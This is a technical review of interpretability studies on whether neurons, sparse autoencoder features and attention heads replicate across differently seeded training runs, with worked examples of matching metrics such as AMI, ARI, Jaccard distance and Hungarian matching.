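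After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token yes or no, based on a property such as whether it contains a digit. The test's score for a neuron is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that the labels explain. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 on every token that contains a digit and 0 on all others, the digit test's score is 1.

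Most of the classifiable neurons belonged to a few families. Neurons in the most common family each respond to one particular word or piece of a word and are mainly in the first two layers. They include "alphabet neurons", which each respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it; 18 of the 26 letters had at least one. Other neurons respond to the previous token, to position in the text regardless of the words, to grammatical features such as plurals and negation, or to topics such as medicine or places in Canada. Many of the neurons had near duplicates within the same run.

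The weighted sum that a universal neuron computes is usually negative and occasionally very large, whereas for other neurons it roughly follows a normal distribution. Gurnee and colleagues infer that universal neurons tend to respond to a single feature and are otherwise inactive. They also infer that these neurons are important, because their weights are larger than those of other neurons and training penalises large weights. Both inferences are indirect. Rare large values dominate a correlation, so two neurons that both respond strongly to a few of the same inputs can pass the threshold even if many of their weaker responses differ. Gurnee and colleagues consider a similar explanation for the near duplicates.

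They also examined how each neuron's output weights affect the possible next tokens. "Prediction neurons" raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and "suppression neurons" lower it. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, until suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. This pattern is nearly identical in all five runs of the larger GPT-2, although only about one neuron in 80 has a close counterpart in the other runs. It is also similar in five Pythia models from 410M to 6.9B parameters.

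There is less evidence for some rarer roles. One neuron in the last layer has large weights but barely favours any token over another. Raising its activation makes the final normalisation shrink the differences between the tokens' scores, which makes the model's prediction less certain. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron in the small GPT-2, but they intervened on only one run of each model size.

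### Three checkpoints of the same runs

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured the same five small GPT-2 runs at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each threshold.

| Training step | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
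| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The share grows slightly during training, but it depends far more on the threshold. At step 300,000, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 makes the share almost five times as large.

Nandan and colleagues' 5.71% is not directly comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' 4.16%. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a neuron's excess over four runs before applying the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues applied it to each pair of runs separately. A neuron with excesses of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 averages 0.475 and misses the threshold under the first method, but counts as universal in two of the four pairs under the second. Nandan and colleagues also used a smaller text sample. A neuron that responds once in a million tokens would respond about 100 times in Gurnee and colleagues' sample but five times in theirs, which makes its correlations much noisier. Both studies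 used the same runs, so their agreement does not show whether the findings would hold for new seeds.

At Nandan and colleagues' first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training, the share of universal neurons had already reached 83% of its later value. They conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but without earlier checkpoints the time of first appearance remains unknown. Over 80% of universal neurons still met the criterion at the next checkpoint. This figure was over 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5.

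They also tested what the neurons contribute by ablating them, or setting their outputs to zero. Ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions considerably, most of all in the first layer. Ablating "all" non-universal neurons reportedly changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this would mean that a language model works almost normally without about 95% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. The control may have been a smaller sample, but the paper does not describe one. A fair control would ablate the same number of neurons, in the same layers and with equally large weights, because neurons with large weights should matter more whether or not they are universal.

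### Seed dependence of the most important words

The frequently quoted figure that 40% to 60% of a model's most important units differ between seeds refers to words in the input, not neurons. It comes from *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, for which Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained small convolutional and recurrent text classifiers with ten seeds each. For every test text, they ranked the words by how much attention the model gave them and compared the top 20% between runs. Rankings based on gradients and on a simplified local model were similarly unstable.

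Their measure was the Jaccard distance, 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the two sets of top words. Sentences in one of their datasets average 19 words, so the top 20% is about four words. If two runs share three of the four, the sets together contain five different words and the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 40%, although only one word in four has changed.

If the 40% to 60% are Jaccard distances, about 25% to 43% of each run's top words are missing from the other's. Two random selections of 20% of the words would have a distance of about 89%, so the runs agree far better than chance. They also start from the same pretrained word vectors, which probably increases their agreement. Madhyastha and Jain reduced the disagreement by averaging the weights over all training steps, which cut the divergence between the runs' attention by about 60% in one comparison.

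### Equally good clusters with different members

In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained two kinds of image classifier, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with three seeds each. They labeled the images only by broad class, such as "bird" or "furniture", though each broad class contained four narrower ones. At each layer, they grouped the images of a broad class into clusters with similar vectors and checked how well the clusters matched the narrower classes. This let them measure both the curve of this match across layers and the clusters underlying it in the same networks.

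For this they used adjusted mutual information (AMI). Mutual information, MI, is the amount that an image's cluster reveals about its true class. Some of it arises by chance, and AMI subtracts that part:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (maximum MI − expected MI).

A perfect clustering scores 1 and a random one about 0. (The maximum is usually taken to be the average entropy of the two groupings.)

They compared the clusters of two runs using the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The Rand index is the share of image pairs that are either together in both groupings or apart in both. ARI corrects this share for chance in the same way, so it is also 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

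In an example with eight images, images 1 to 4 belong to one hidden class and images 5 to 8 to the other. Run A forms the clusters {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6, 7, 8}, and run B forms {1, 2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 7, 8}. Each run puts two images in the wrong cluster, so both have an AMI of 0.08 with the true classes. But each cluster of run A is split evenly between the two clusters of run B. The runs agree on whether two images belong together for only 12 of the 28 pairs, fewer than the 14.3 expected by chance, so their ARI is −0.17.

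Nguyen and Kornblith found the same pattern in their networks. The AMI curves over the layers were nearly identical for the three seeds, while the ARI between seeds was low in most layers. The clustering method is deterministic, so the difference comes from the networks, but the method may exaggerate how much their representations differ, because a small shift in a few vectors can move a whole group of images to another cluster. Clustering one network's vectors twice, with a little noise added, would measure this effect.

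Runs agreed more when the hidden classes were easier to find. In one experiment, Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the hidden narrow classes to broad classes at random, so that a single label covered very different objects. The clusters in the last layers then matched the hidden classes much more closely and were similar across runs. Runs that recover the true classes must produce the same clusters, whereas runs that recover them poorly, as with the natural classes, can be equally inaccurate but produce different clusters.

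### Whether neurons are the right unit

Gurnee and colleagues conclude from their own results that a low share of matched neurons may mean only that neurons are the wrong thing to match. For example, if a neuron in one run is an equal mixture of 16 unrelated neurons in another, it correlates at only 0.25 with each of them and counts as unmatched, although the second run contains all of its information. On this view, researchers should compare groups of neurons or other units, such as the features of sparse autoencoders.

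In an early test, *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) compared groups of neurons instead of individual ones, and found very low similarity between separately trained networks in almost all convolutional layers. It counted two groups as matching if weighted sums of the neurons in each group could closely reproduce every neuron in the other. This criterion can match a neuron that mixes 16 neurons from another run, if other neurons in its own run supply the remaining combinations. The criterion is strict, since a neuron that the other group reproduces only in part counts as unmatched, but the result does not fit the idea that separate runs learn the same subspaces in different coordinates.

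A network depends on the particular directions of its neurons, even though another run may learn different ones. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated the inputs to the nonlinear function in one layer of a trained image classifier, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. The later layers could not undo the rotation. When they rotated and froze the layers one after another, the error rose about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

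The same study shows why neuron matches should be compared with a baseline from untrained networks. At every width but the smallest, neurons matched better between two untrained networks than between two trained ones. Widening the networks lowered the loss barrier between them but hardly improved the match between their neurons. A low barrier, like the one Li and Shen found between aligned language models, therefore does not show that individual neurons correspond.

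Brown and colleagues copied the first two blocks of one trained network into another, froze them and trained the rest from new random weights. Neurons in the later layers then matched much better between the two networks than between networks trained fully separately. Much of the disagreement between runs thus seems to begin in the first layers, with later layers adapting to the directions they receive.

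## Sparse autoencoder features in repeated runs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers describe a network using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than individual neurons. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, together with the inputs that activate it, is a feature. If neurons are the wrong thing to match between runs, as Gurnee and colleagues suspect, features are an obvious alternative.

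Most tests of whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features replicate keep one language model and retrain only the SAE. Both SAEs then receive the same activations in the same coordinates, so there are no reordered neurons or rotated residual stream to complicate the comparison. Any difference between their features comes from the SAEs rather than the language model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

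For an activation vector h with d numbers, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z holds one nonnegative activation per feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The number of features is usually much larger than d. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i (its decoder vector), and row i of W_enc (its encoder vector) determines when the feature is active. If only features 7 and 90 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction is twice direction 7, plus half of direction 90, plus the constant b_dec.

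Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty discourages the use of many features at once. In the older design, σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, and the penalty is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the activations. The newer TopK design keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

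### Matching two dictionaries

The loss does not depend on how the features are numbered, so a comparison of two runs has to begin by pairing their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity without trying every possible pairing. Suppose feature A1 in one SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with B1 in the other and 0.80 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.10 with B2. Pairing the most similar features first gives A1–B1 and A2–B2, totaling 1.00. The Hungarian algorithm gives A1–B2 and A2–B1, totaling 1.65.

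Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth block of neurons in Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. The researchers matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this criterion, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

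The threshold is far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in 768 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.15. The threshold also falls in a gap between two groups of matched pairs, one with high similarity and one with low similarity. Matching each feature to its nearest neighbour instead of its Hungarian partner hardly changed the result.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the same Pythia activations, for a total of nine. On average, 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have been unmatched. Features must therefore vary widely in how often they recur, from almost always to almost never. The curve they fitted to the share of unmatched features levels off above zero as more SAEs are added, although nine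 SAEs are few for such an extrapolation.

Some features that don't recur across runs are still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature from texts that activate it, then scored how well the explanation predicted which new texts would activate the feature. Shared features scored higher on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature it was matched with in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another would have found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

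### How often a feature returns in 96 runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how likely each feature is to return. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, with 16,384 features and k = 64, again varying only the initial weights. They then picked one SAE and checked, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contain a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. The reappearance probability is estimated as

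p = (number of SAEs with a match) / 95,

so a feature that returns in 76 of the 95 has p = 0.8.

The average was about 0.75, but the distribution had two peaks, one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. Gerasimov and colleagues call features with p of at least 0.95 stable and those with p of at most 0.05 unstable. In their comparison of SAE designs, 52% of the features in this setting were stable and 10% were unstable. Another table in the paper lists 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, and they do not explain the difference.

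The split into stable and unstable features is useful, but by the first pair of figures it leaves out 38% of the dictionary. Those features must reappear in roughly 60% of runs to bring the overall average to 0.75.

These SAEs look much more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose's, perhaps partly because the criterion ignores the encoder vectors. The SAEs also differ in language model, place in the network and number of features. The closest comparison is with Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs on Pythia-160M, which have 32,768 features. Only 8% to 11% of those features were unstable, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that 35% of features appeared in only one SAE. However, Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream, while Paulo and Belrose used the output of a block of neurons.

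The agreement between runs depends on what GPT-2 has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control, the share of features that recurred across runs fell sharply. Automatic explanations of those features could still score highly, so a high-scoring explanation is not evidence that a feature would recur in another run, or even that the language model has learned anything.

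### What the unstable features contribute

The automatic explanations of unstable features mostly concern spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr". The word "substring" appears in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the explanations alone.

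Unstable features are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To account for this when testing their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues compared the damage from setting N randomly chosen stable features to zero with the damage from zeroing 4N unstable ones. The 4N unstable features are active about 1.6 times as often in total as the N stable ones, but their activations tend to be weaker, so the two interventions remove roughly the same amount of activation.

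They measured the damage to the reconstruction with explained variance,

EV = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction has an EV of 1, always predicting the average gives 0, and anything worse is negative. Zeroing the unstable features lowered EV only slightly, while zeroing a quarter as many stable ones lowered it considerably. Next-token loss showed the same pattern when the damaged reconstructions replaced the original activations inside GPT-2.

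In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 features that recurred most often. After brief tuning, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, whereas one built from the least reproducible features did worse than an SAE that started from random weights. But the tuning also moved some of the reproducible features towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction too.

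### Different features in the same subspace

Two SAEs can disagree on every feature and still cover the same part of the activation space. Suppose the first learns four perpendicular directions:

a₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 0, 0), a₃ = (0, 0, 1, 0), a₄ = (0, 0, 0, 1)

The second learns a rotated set:

b₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), b₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), b₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), b₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

All eight vectors have length 1, and the cosine between any a and any b is 0.5 or −0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, no feature matches, so the score is 0%. But both sets span the same four-dimensional space, because a₁ = ½(b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄) and similar sums produce the other three.

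The data determine whether an SAE's training loss favors one dictionary over the other. The vector (2, 2, 0, 0) equals both 2a₁ + 2a₂ and 2b₁ + 2b₃, so either dictionary describes it exactly with two active features. The same is true of (2, 0, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 2). If the data contained only such vectors, both dictionaries would have the same loss, and which one the SAE learned would depend on its initial weights. The vector (3, 0, 0, 0) favors the first dictionary, because it requires one feature from the first and all four from the second.

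Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such shared subspaces in their SAEs. They computed the effective rank of each group of decoder vectors, which estimates how many dimensions the vectors fill evenly. The effective rank was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features, depending on the cut-off, and about 80% for an equal number of stable features. They also found that the space spanned by the main directions of one SAE's unstable features contained nearly as much of a second SAE's unstable features as the space spanned by the second SAE's own main directions.

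The overlap is less striking than it sounds, because any 500-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space contains on average about 65% of the squared length of a random vector. Both SAEs also take the same activations as input, so they are bound to be weighted towards the directions in which those activations vary.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the size of the subspace. They trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one SAE, then applied it to another. Its F1 was about 0.7 in both. If a tenth of all features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would give an F1 of only 0.18. Unstable features therefore occur in recognisably the same region of the activation space in each SAE.

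Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial dataset with known true directions. It has 32 dimensions and 100 directions, 20 of which lie in a single plane, and each data point is the sum of eight directions. SAEs trained on these data recovered the other 80 directions almost every time, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. This shows that crowding many directions into a small subspace is enough to make features unstable. They acknowledge that it does not prove all unstable features in language models arise this way.

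### Activation function, sparsity and dictionary size

The design of an SAE greatly affects how stable its features are across runs. One design, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for SAEs with 16,384 features at layer 7 of GPT-2.

| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
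|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are the most reproducible but reconstruct the activations least accurately. Among TopK SAEs, allowing more active features improves reconstruction but makes the features less stable. However, a JumpReLU SAE with 93 active features reconstructs the activations as well as the best TopK SAE and has a third as many unstable features, so better reconstruction does not always reduce stability.

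Paulo and Belrose likewise found that ReLU SAEs share more features than TopK ones and that a larger k reduces the overlap. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, reported that SAEs share more than 90% of their features.

Longer training increased the overlap in both studies, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

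The two studies agree less well on dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model and layer. When they enlarged the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

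### Match rates in other kinds of model

Three papers from 2026 report similar checks on SAEs trained for other purposes. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the kinds of step a language model takes when it reasons at length. They averaged the activations over each sentence and trained an SAE with 15 features. Across five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched.

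Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, studied a small transformer trained on coded hospital records. Only 21% of their SAE features were reproducible across three seeds. The strongest single predictor of death was a feature that responded to signs of heart damage together with a high white blood cell count, but the researchers warn readers to treat such individual features as illustrations. They suggest the match rate is low because the model is small, but Paulo and Belrose found more shared features in smaller models.

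The lowest replication rate comes from a network that designs drug molecules. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, trained five SAEs with 1,024 features each on the network's internal vectors. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in another SAE averaged 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries, and fewer than 1% of features had a match above 0.7. The reconstruction error replicated closely even though the features did not, varying by only about 6% between seeds (0.00151 ± 0.00009).

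The small amount of data likely contributed to the disagreement between runs. The SAEs were trained on the vectors of about 29,000 molecules, or 28 per feature, whereas SAEs on language models train on billions of tokens. Each vector also activated 64 features on average, although it has only 256 dimensions, and both studies of language models found less agreement when more features were active.

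| Study | Model | Features | Matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
| A S and colleagues | Drug-design network | 1,024 | 0.97% |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Hospital-record transformer | 3,072 | 21% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

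The rates do not fall steadily as dictionaries grow, but everything else in the table changes too, so the effect of dictionary size can only be judged within one study. For example, the figure for GPT-2 is an average over 95 comparisons of decoder vectors alone, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match.

### Do larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones?

Because SAE features are unstable, some researchers doubt that a network has a definite set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the view that it does in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each vector is a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed but very long list, and prove that an SAE of limited size should recover the atoms that occur most often in its training data. A larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones.

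One study trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAE had a match in all five larger SAEs, at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. When SAEs with 16,384 features were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of their features matched. The rate for principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, never exceeded 15%, so similar data alone does not explain the overlap between SAEs.

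More common features were also more likely to persist. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features are active less often, and it suggests that disagreement between SAEs is concentrated among rare features. But the two accounts differ on why those features are unstable. Peng and colleagues assume that no atom can be closely approximated by a combination of a few others. Twenty directions in one plane violate that assumption, because any two that are not parallel can be combined to give a third. If language models contain such crowded subspaces, the theorem doesn't cover them, and a larger dictionary won't necessarily make their features stable.

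### Retraining the language model

A newly trained language model may use different coordinates for its residual stream, which makes comparing features harder. *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, by the independent researcher Jordan McCann, tests whether a rotation is the only difference. McCann used nine runs of Pythia-70M and applied an SAE trained on the first run to the activations of the others. In most layers the explained variance was negative, so the reconstructions were worse than a constant guess. He then looked for the rotation R that minimises

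‖A_N R − A₁‖,

where the rows of A₁ and A_N are the activations of the first run and of another run on the same tokens. After he rotated the activations of the other run by R, the same SAE reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99.

R was statistically indistinguishable from a random rotation. The expected distance between a random rotation in 512 dimensions and the identity matrix (no rotation) is √(2 × 512) = 32, and the measured distance averaged 31.99. McCann concludes that the runs learn the same features in randomly rotated coordinates.

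These numbers are weaker evidence for shared features than they appear. McCann also trained a tiny transformer on a bracket-matching task. After rotation, the SAE reconstructed the activations of other runs of this model with an explained variance of 0.976 to 0.990, but it also reached 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. Rotating one run's activations so that their distribution has roughly the same shape as another's may therefore be almost enough for a high score. The randomness of R is not evidence for shared features either, because random initial weights would give two runs unrelated coordinates even if they learned different features.

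A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. In the Pythia models, the correlation between a feature's activations in the two runs was close to zero without the rotation. The rotation raised the average to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. Many features still behaved differently, as only 15% to 51% had correlations above 0.5.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. He trained a separate SAE on each run and compared the decoder vectors without rotating them. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates of two runs were unrelated, the best match among about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions should be around 0.16. One possible explanation is that the SAEs all started from the same random weights and many of their decoder vectors moved little during training. Paulo and Belrose raise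 a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The developers told them that every SAE started from the same seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect this contributed to the agreement another group had found between features of neighbouring layers. Retraining McCann's SAEs with separate seeds would show whether the high cosines remain.

The rotation result comes from one author's work on two small models and should count as unreplicated. In a blog post about it, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann asks for scrutiny of the claim that R is random and says that a pair of large models for which the rotation does not improve reconstruction would refute his account. The post also recommends rotating steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) before using them in another run, but it lists the benefit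 only as a prediction.

To compare features between architectures, researchers can run both models on the same text and correlate the features' activations, as they do for neurons. They can't start from the decoder directions, because the cosine between two decoder vectors is undefined if, for example, one model's residual stream has 512 channels and the other's has 768. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) identified corresponding SAE features in language models of different architectures in *Towards Universality*, one of the studies that Gerasimov and colleagues cite.

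Matching features by activation requires a baseline from untrained models, as it does for neurons, and the match rates are not interchangeable with those from matching by direction. For one of their embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAE persisted in all larger SAEs when matched by direction, but only 59.7% did when matched by activation.

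## Attention heads: when they form and where they sit

Attention heads are easier to compare between runs than neurons or features. A head distributes its attention over the tokens of the input text, and every run can receive the same text, whereas neurons and features are hard to match because each run has its own internal coordinates.

### Attention to the previous token

A head's attention pattern for a given text is a table with one row per token. Each row lists the weights that the token gives to itself and to every earlier token, and the weights in a row sum to 1. A head might have this pattern for "the cat sat down":

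| | the | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | | | |
| **cat** | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| **sat** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| **down** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

This head attends mainly to the previous token. Trott calls such heads 1-back heads and measures their behaviour with

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where n is the number of tokens and A_h(i, j) is the weight that head h gives from token i to token j. The sum starts at 2 because the first token has no predecessor. The head in the table scores (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly would score 0.36 on these four tokens but only 0.14 on a sentence of 20, so the chance baseline depends on sentence length.

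### Five kinds of correspondence

Two runs that both contain a 1-back head may still differ in where it sits or when it formed. Trott separates these questions with five criteria for recognising a part in another run. He takes the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers classify cells by function, timing and connections, among other things, and he gives a template for a claim under each criterion. Filled in for 1-back heads, the templates might read as follows.

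| Correspondence | A claim that a new run could refute |
|---|---|
| Function | Every run has a head that attends mainly to the previous token. |
| Position | In every run, this head sits about halfway up the network. |
| Development | In every run, it forms after about 2 billion tokens. |
| Relation | In every run, an induction head sits in the layer after it. |
| Configuration | In every run, its weights occupy the same region of weight space. |

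An induction head continues repeated sequences. If the text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", the head attends from the second "Marie" to "Curie" and makes "Curie" more likely as the next token. It normally relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records that "Curie" came after "Marie".

In Trott's view, two heads must at least share a function to count as the same. Other kinds of agreement make the match more convincing, but heads at different depths can perform the same function.

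### Nine seeds at four sizes

Trott tested development and position on nine of the PolyPythias seeds at each of four sizes (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M). The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. He used 16 checkpoints, 12 of them at or before step 1,000. (His list of the later ones names steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000 but repeats step 1,000, so one is unclear.)

The highest 1-back score of any head in the network, measured at each checkpoint, began to rise around step 1,000, or after roughly 2 billion tokens, in models of all sizes. A single smooth curve, fitted to all 36 runs with training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance. The score curves of two runs of the same size with different seeds correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of runs of different sizes at 0.95.

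These figures show only roughly when the heads form. Suppose the maximum were 0.2 at the first 12 checkpoints and 0.8 at the last four, and individual runs varied around these levels with a standard deviation of 0.06. The two levels alone would then explain 95% of the variance. The high R² therefore shows that all runs go from a low level to a high one between the same two checkpoints. Two runs whose heads formed at steps 600 and 900 would look the same, because no checkpoint lies between steps 512 and 1,000.

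The curve also shows only the highest score among the heads, without identifying the head that has it. If one head scores 0.8 at step 50,000 and later fades while another rises to 0.8, the curve stays flat. A replicated curve therefore supports the claim that every run has some strong 1-back head from a certain point on, but not that the same head stays strong within a run.

Taking the maximum over heads also affects the comparison between model sizes. Trott found that larger models had an earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. But Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24. If head scores followed the same normal distribution in both models, the best of 384 would be about one standard deviation higher than the best of 24. This may explain part of the size effect.

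The position of heads was less consistent across seeds than their timing. In Pythia-14M, the strongest 1-back heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others, and across model sizes they showed only some tendency towards the middle layers. Trott concludes that 1-back heads are systematic in "when" but not in "where" they appear. This may understate the consistency in Pythia-14M, which has six layers. If heads formed in random layers, those from all nine seeds would fall within two neighbouring layers only about once in 4,000 cases. The positional results are also less robust, since they changed when Trott divided 1-back attention by a head's attention to the current token, while the timing results did not.

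His experiment covers only attention patterns. A head can attend to the previous token even if the network makes little use of what the head copies, so the functional claim remains untested.

### Ambiguous words in the same runs

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied a task in which attention to an earlier word should help. The word "lamb" means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and the preceding word shows which meaning is intended. For 504 pairs of sentences, they computed the distance between a model's two vectors for the ambiguous noun and tested how well it predicted human ratings of how related the two meanings are. The distance explained 15% of the variance in ratings for the original Pythia-14M and 60% for the best model, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

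The analysis was repeated on nine seeds of Pythia-14M, using all 154 checkpoints. In every seed, the score changed sharply at similar points, and attention to the disambiguating word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This closely matches the result for 1-back heads, but it is not independent confirmation. Both results come from the same runs, and one researcher worked on both. The disambiguating word also always comes directly before the noun, so a plain 1-back head would attend to it. In the original run, Rivière and Trott separated the two words with a phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two candidate heads in layer 3 still attended to "friendly", but the other attended to "of" instead.

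They also tested whether the model uses these heads, by setting to zero the weights that determine where the heads attend. On average, this lowered the model's score by more than doing the same to other heads in layer 3, and the difference was 21% of the intact score. In Pythia-410M, the effect of disabling six selected heads was tiny and disappeared in the best-performing layer. All these interventions used the original runs, so it is still unknown whether the corresponding heads matter equally in the nine seeds.

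### Matching every head in retrained transformers

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that compared all heads, not only those with a known role. It covered 26 configurations of a GPT-style transformer, trained in a total of 1,210 runs. The 24 configurations with two, four or eight layers had 50 runs each, and the two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2-small had five each.

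To compare two heads, they gave both networks the same prompt, wrote each attention pattern as one long vector and computed the cosine similarity. They averaged this over 100 prompts to get a score s(h, j) for every pair of heads, then defined the stability of head h as

S(h) = average over the other runs of [ highest s(h, j) among heads j in the same layer ].

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the model.

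When Bali and colleagues allowed matches in any layer, the best match for most heads was still at the same depth, though middle-layer heads often matched heads in neighbouring layers. The 1-back heads of Pythia-14M similarly moved between layers 3 and 4. A head's approximate depth seems to be reproducible, but not its exact layer.

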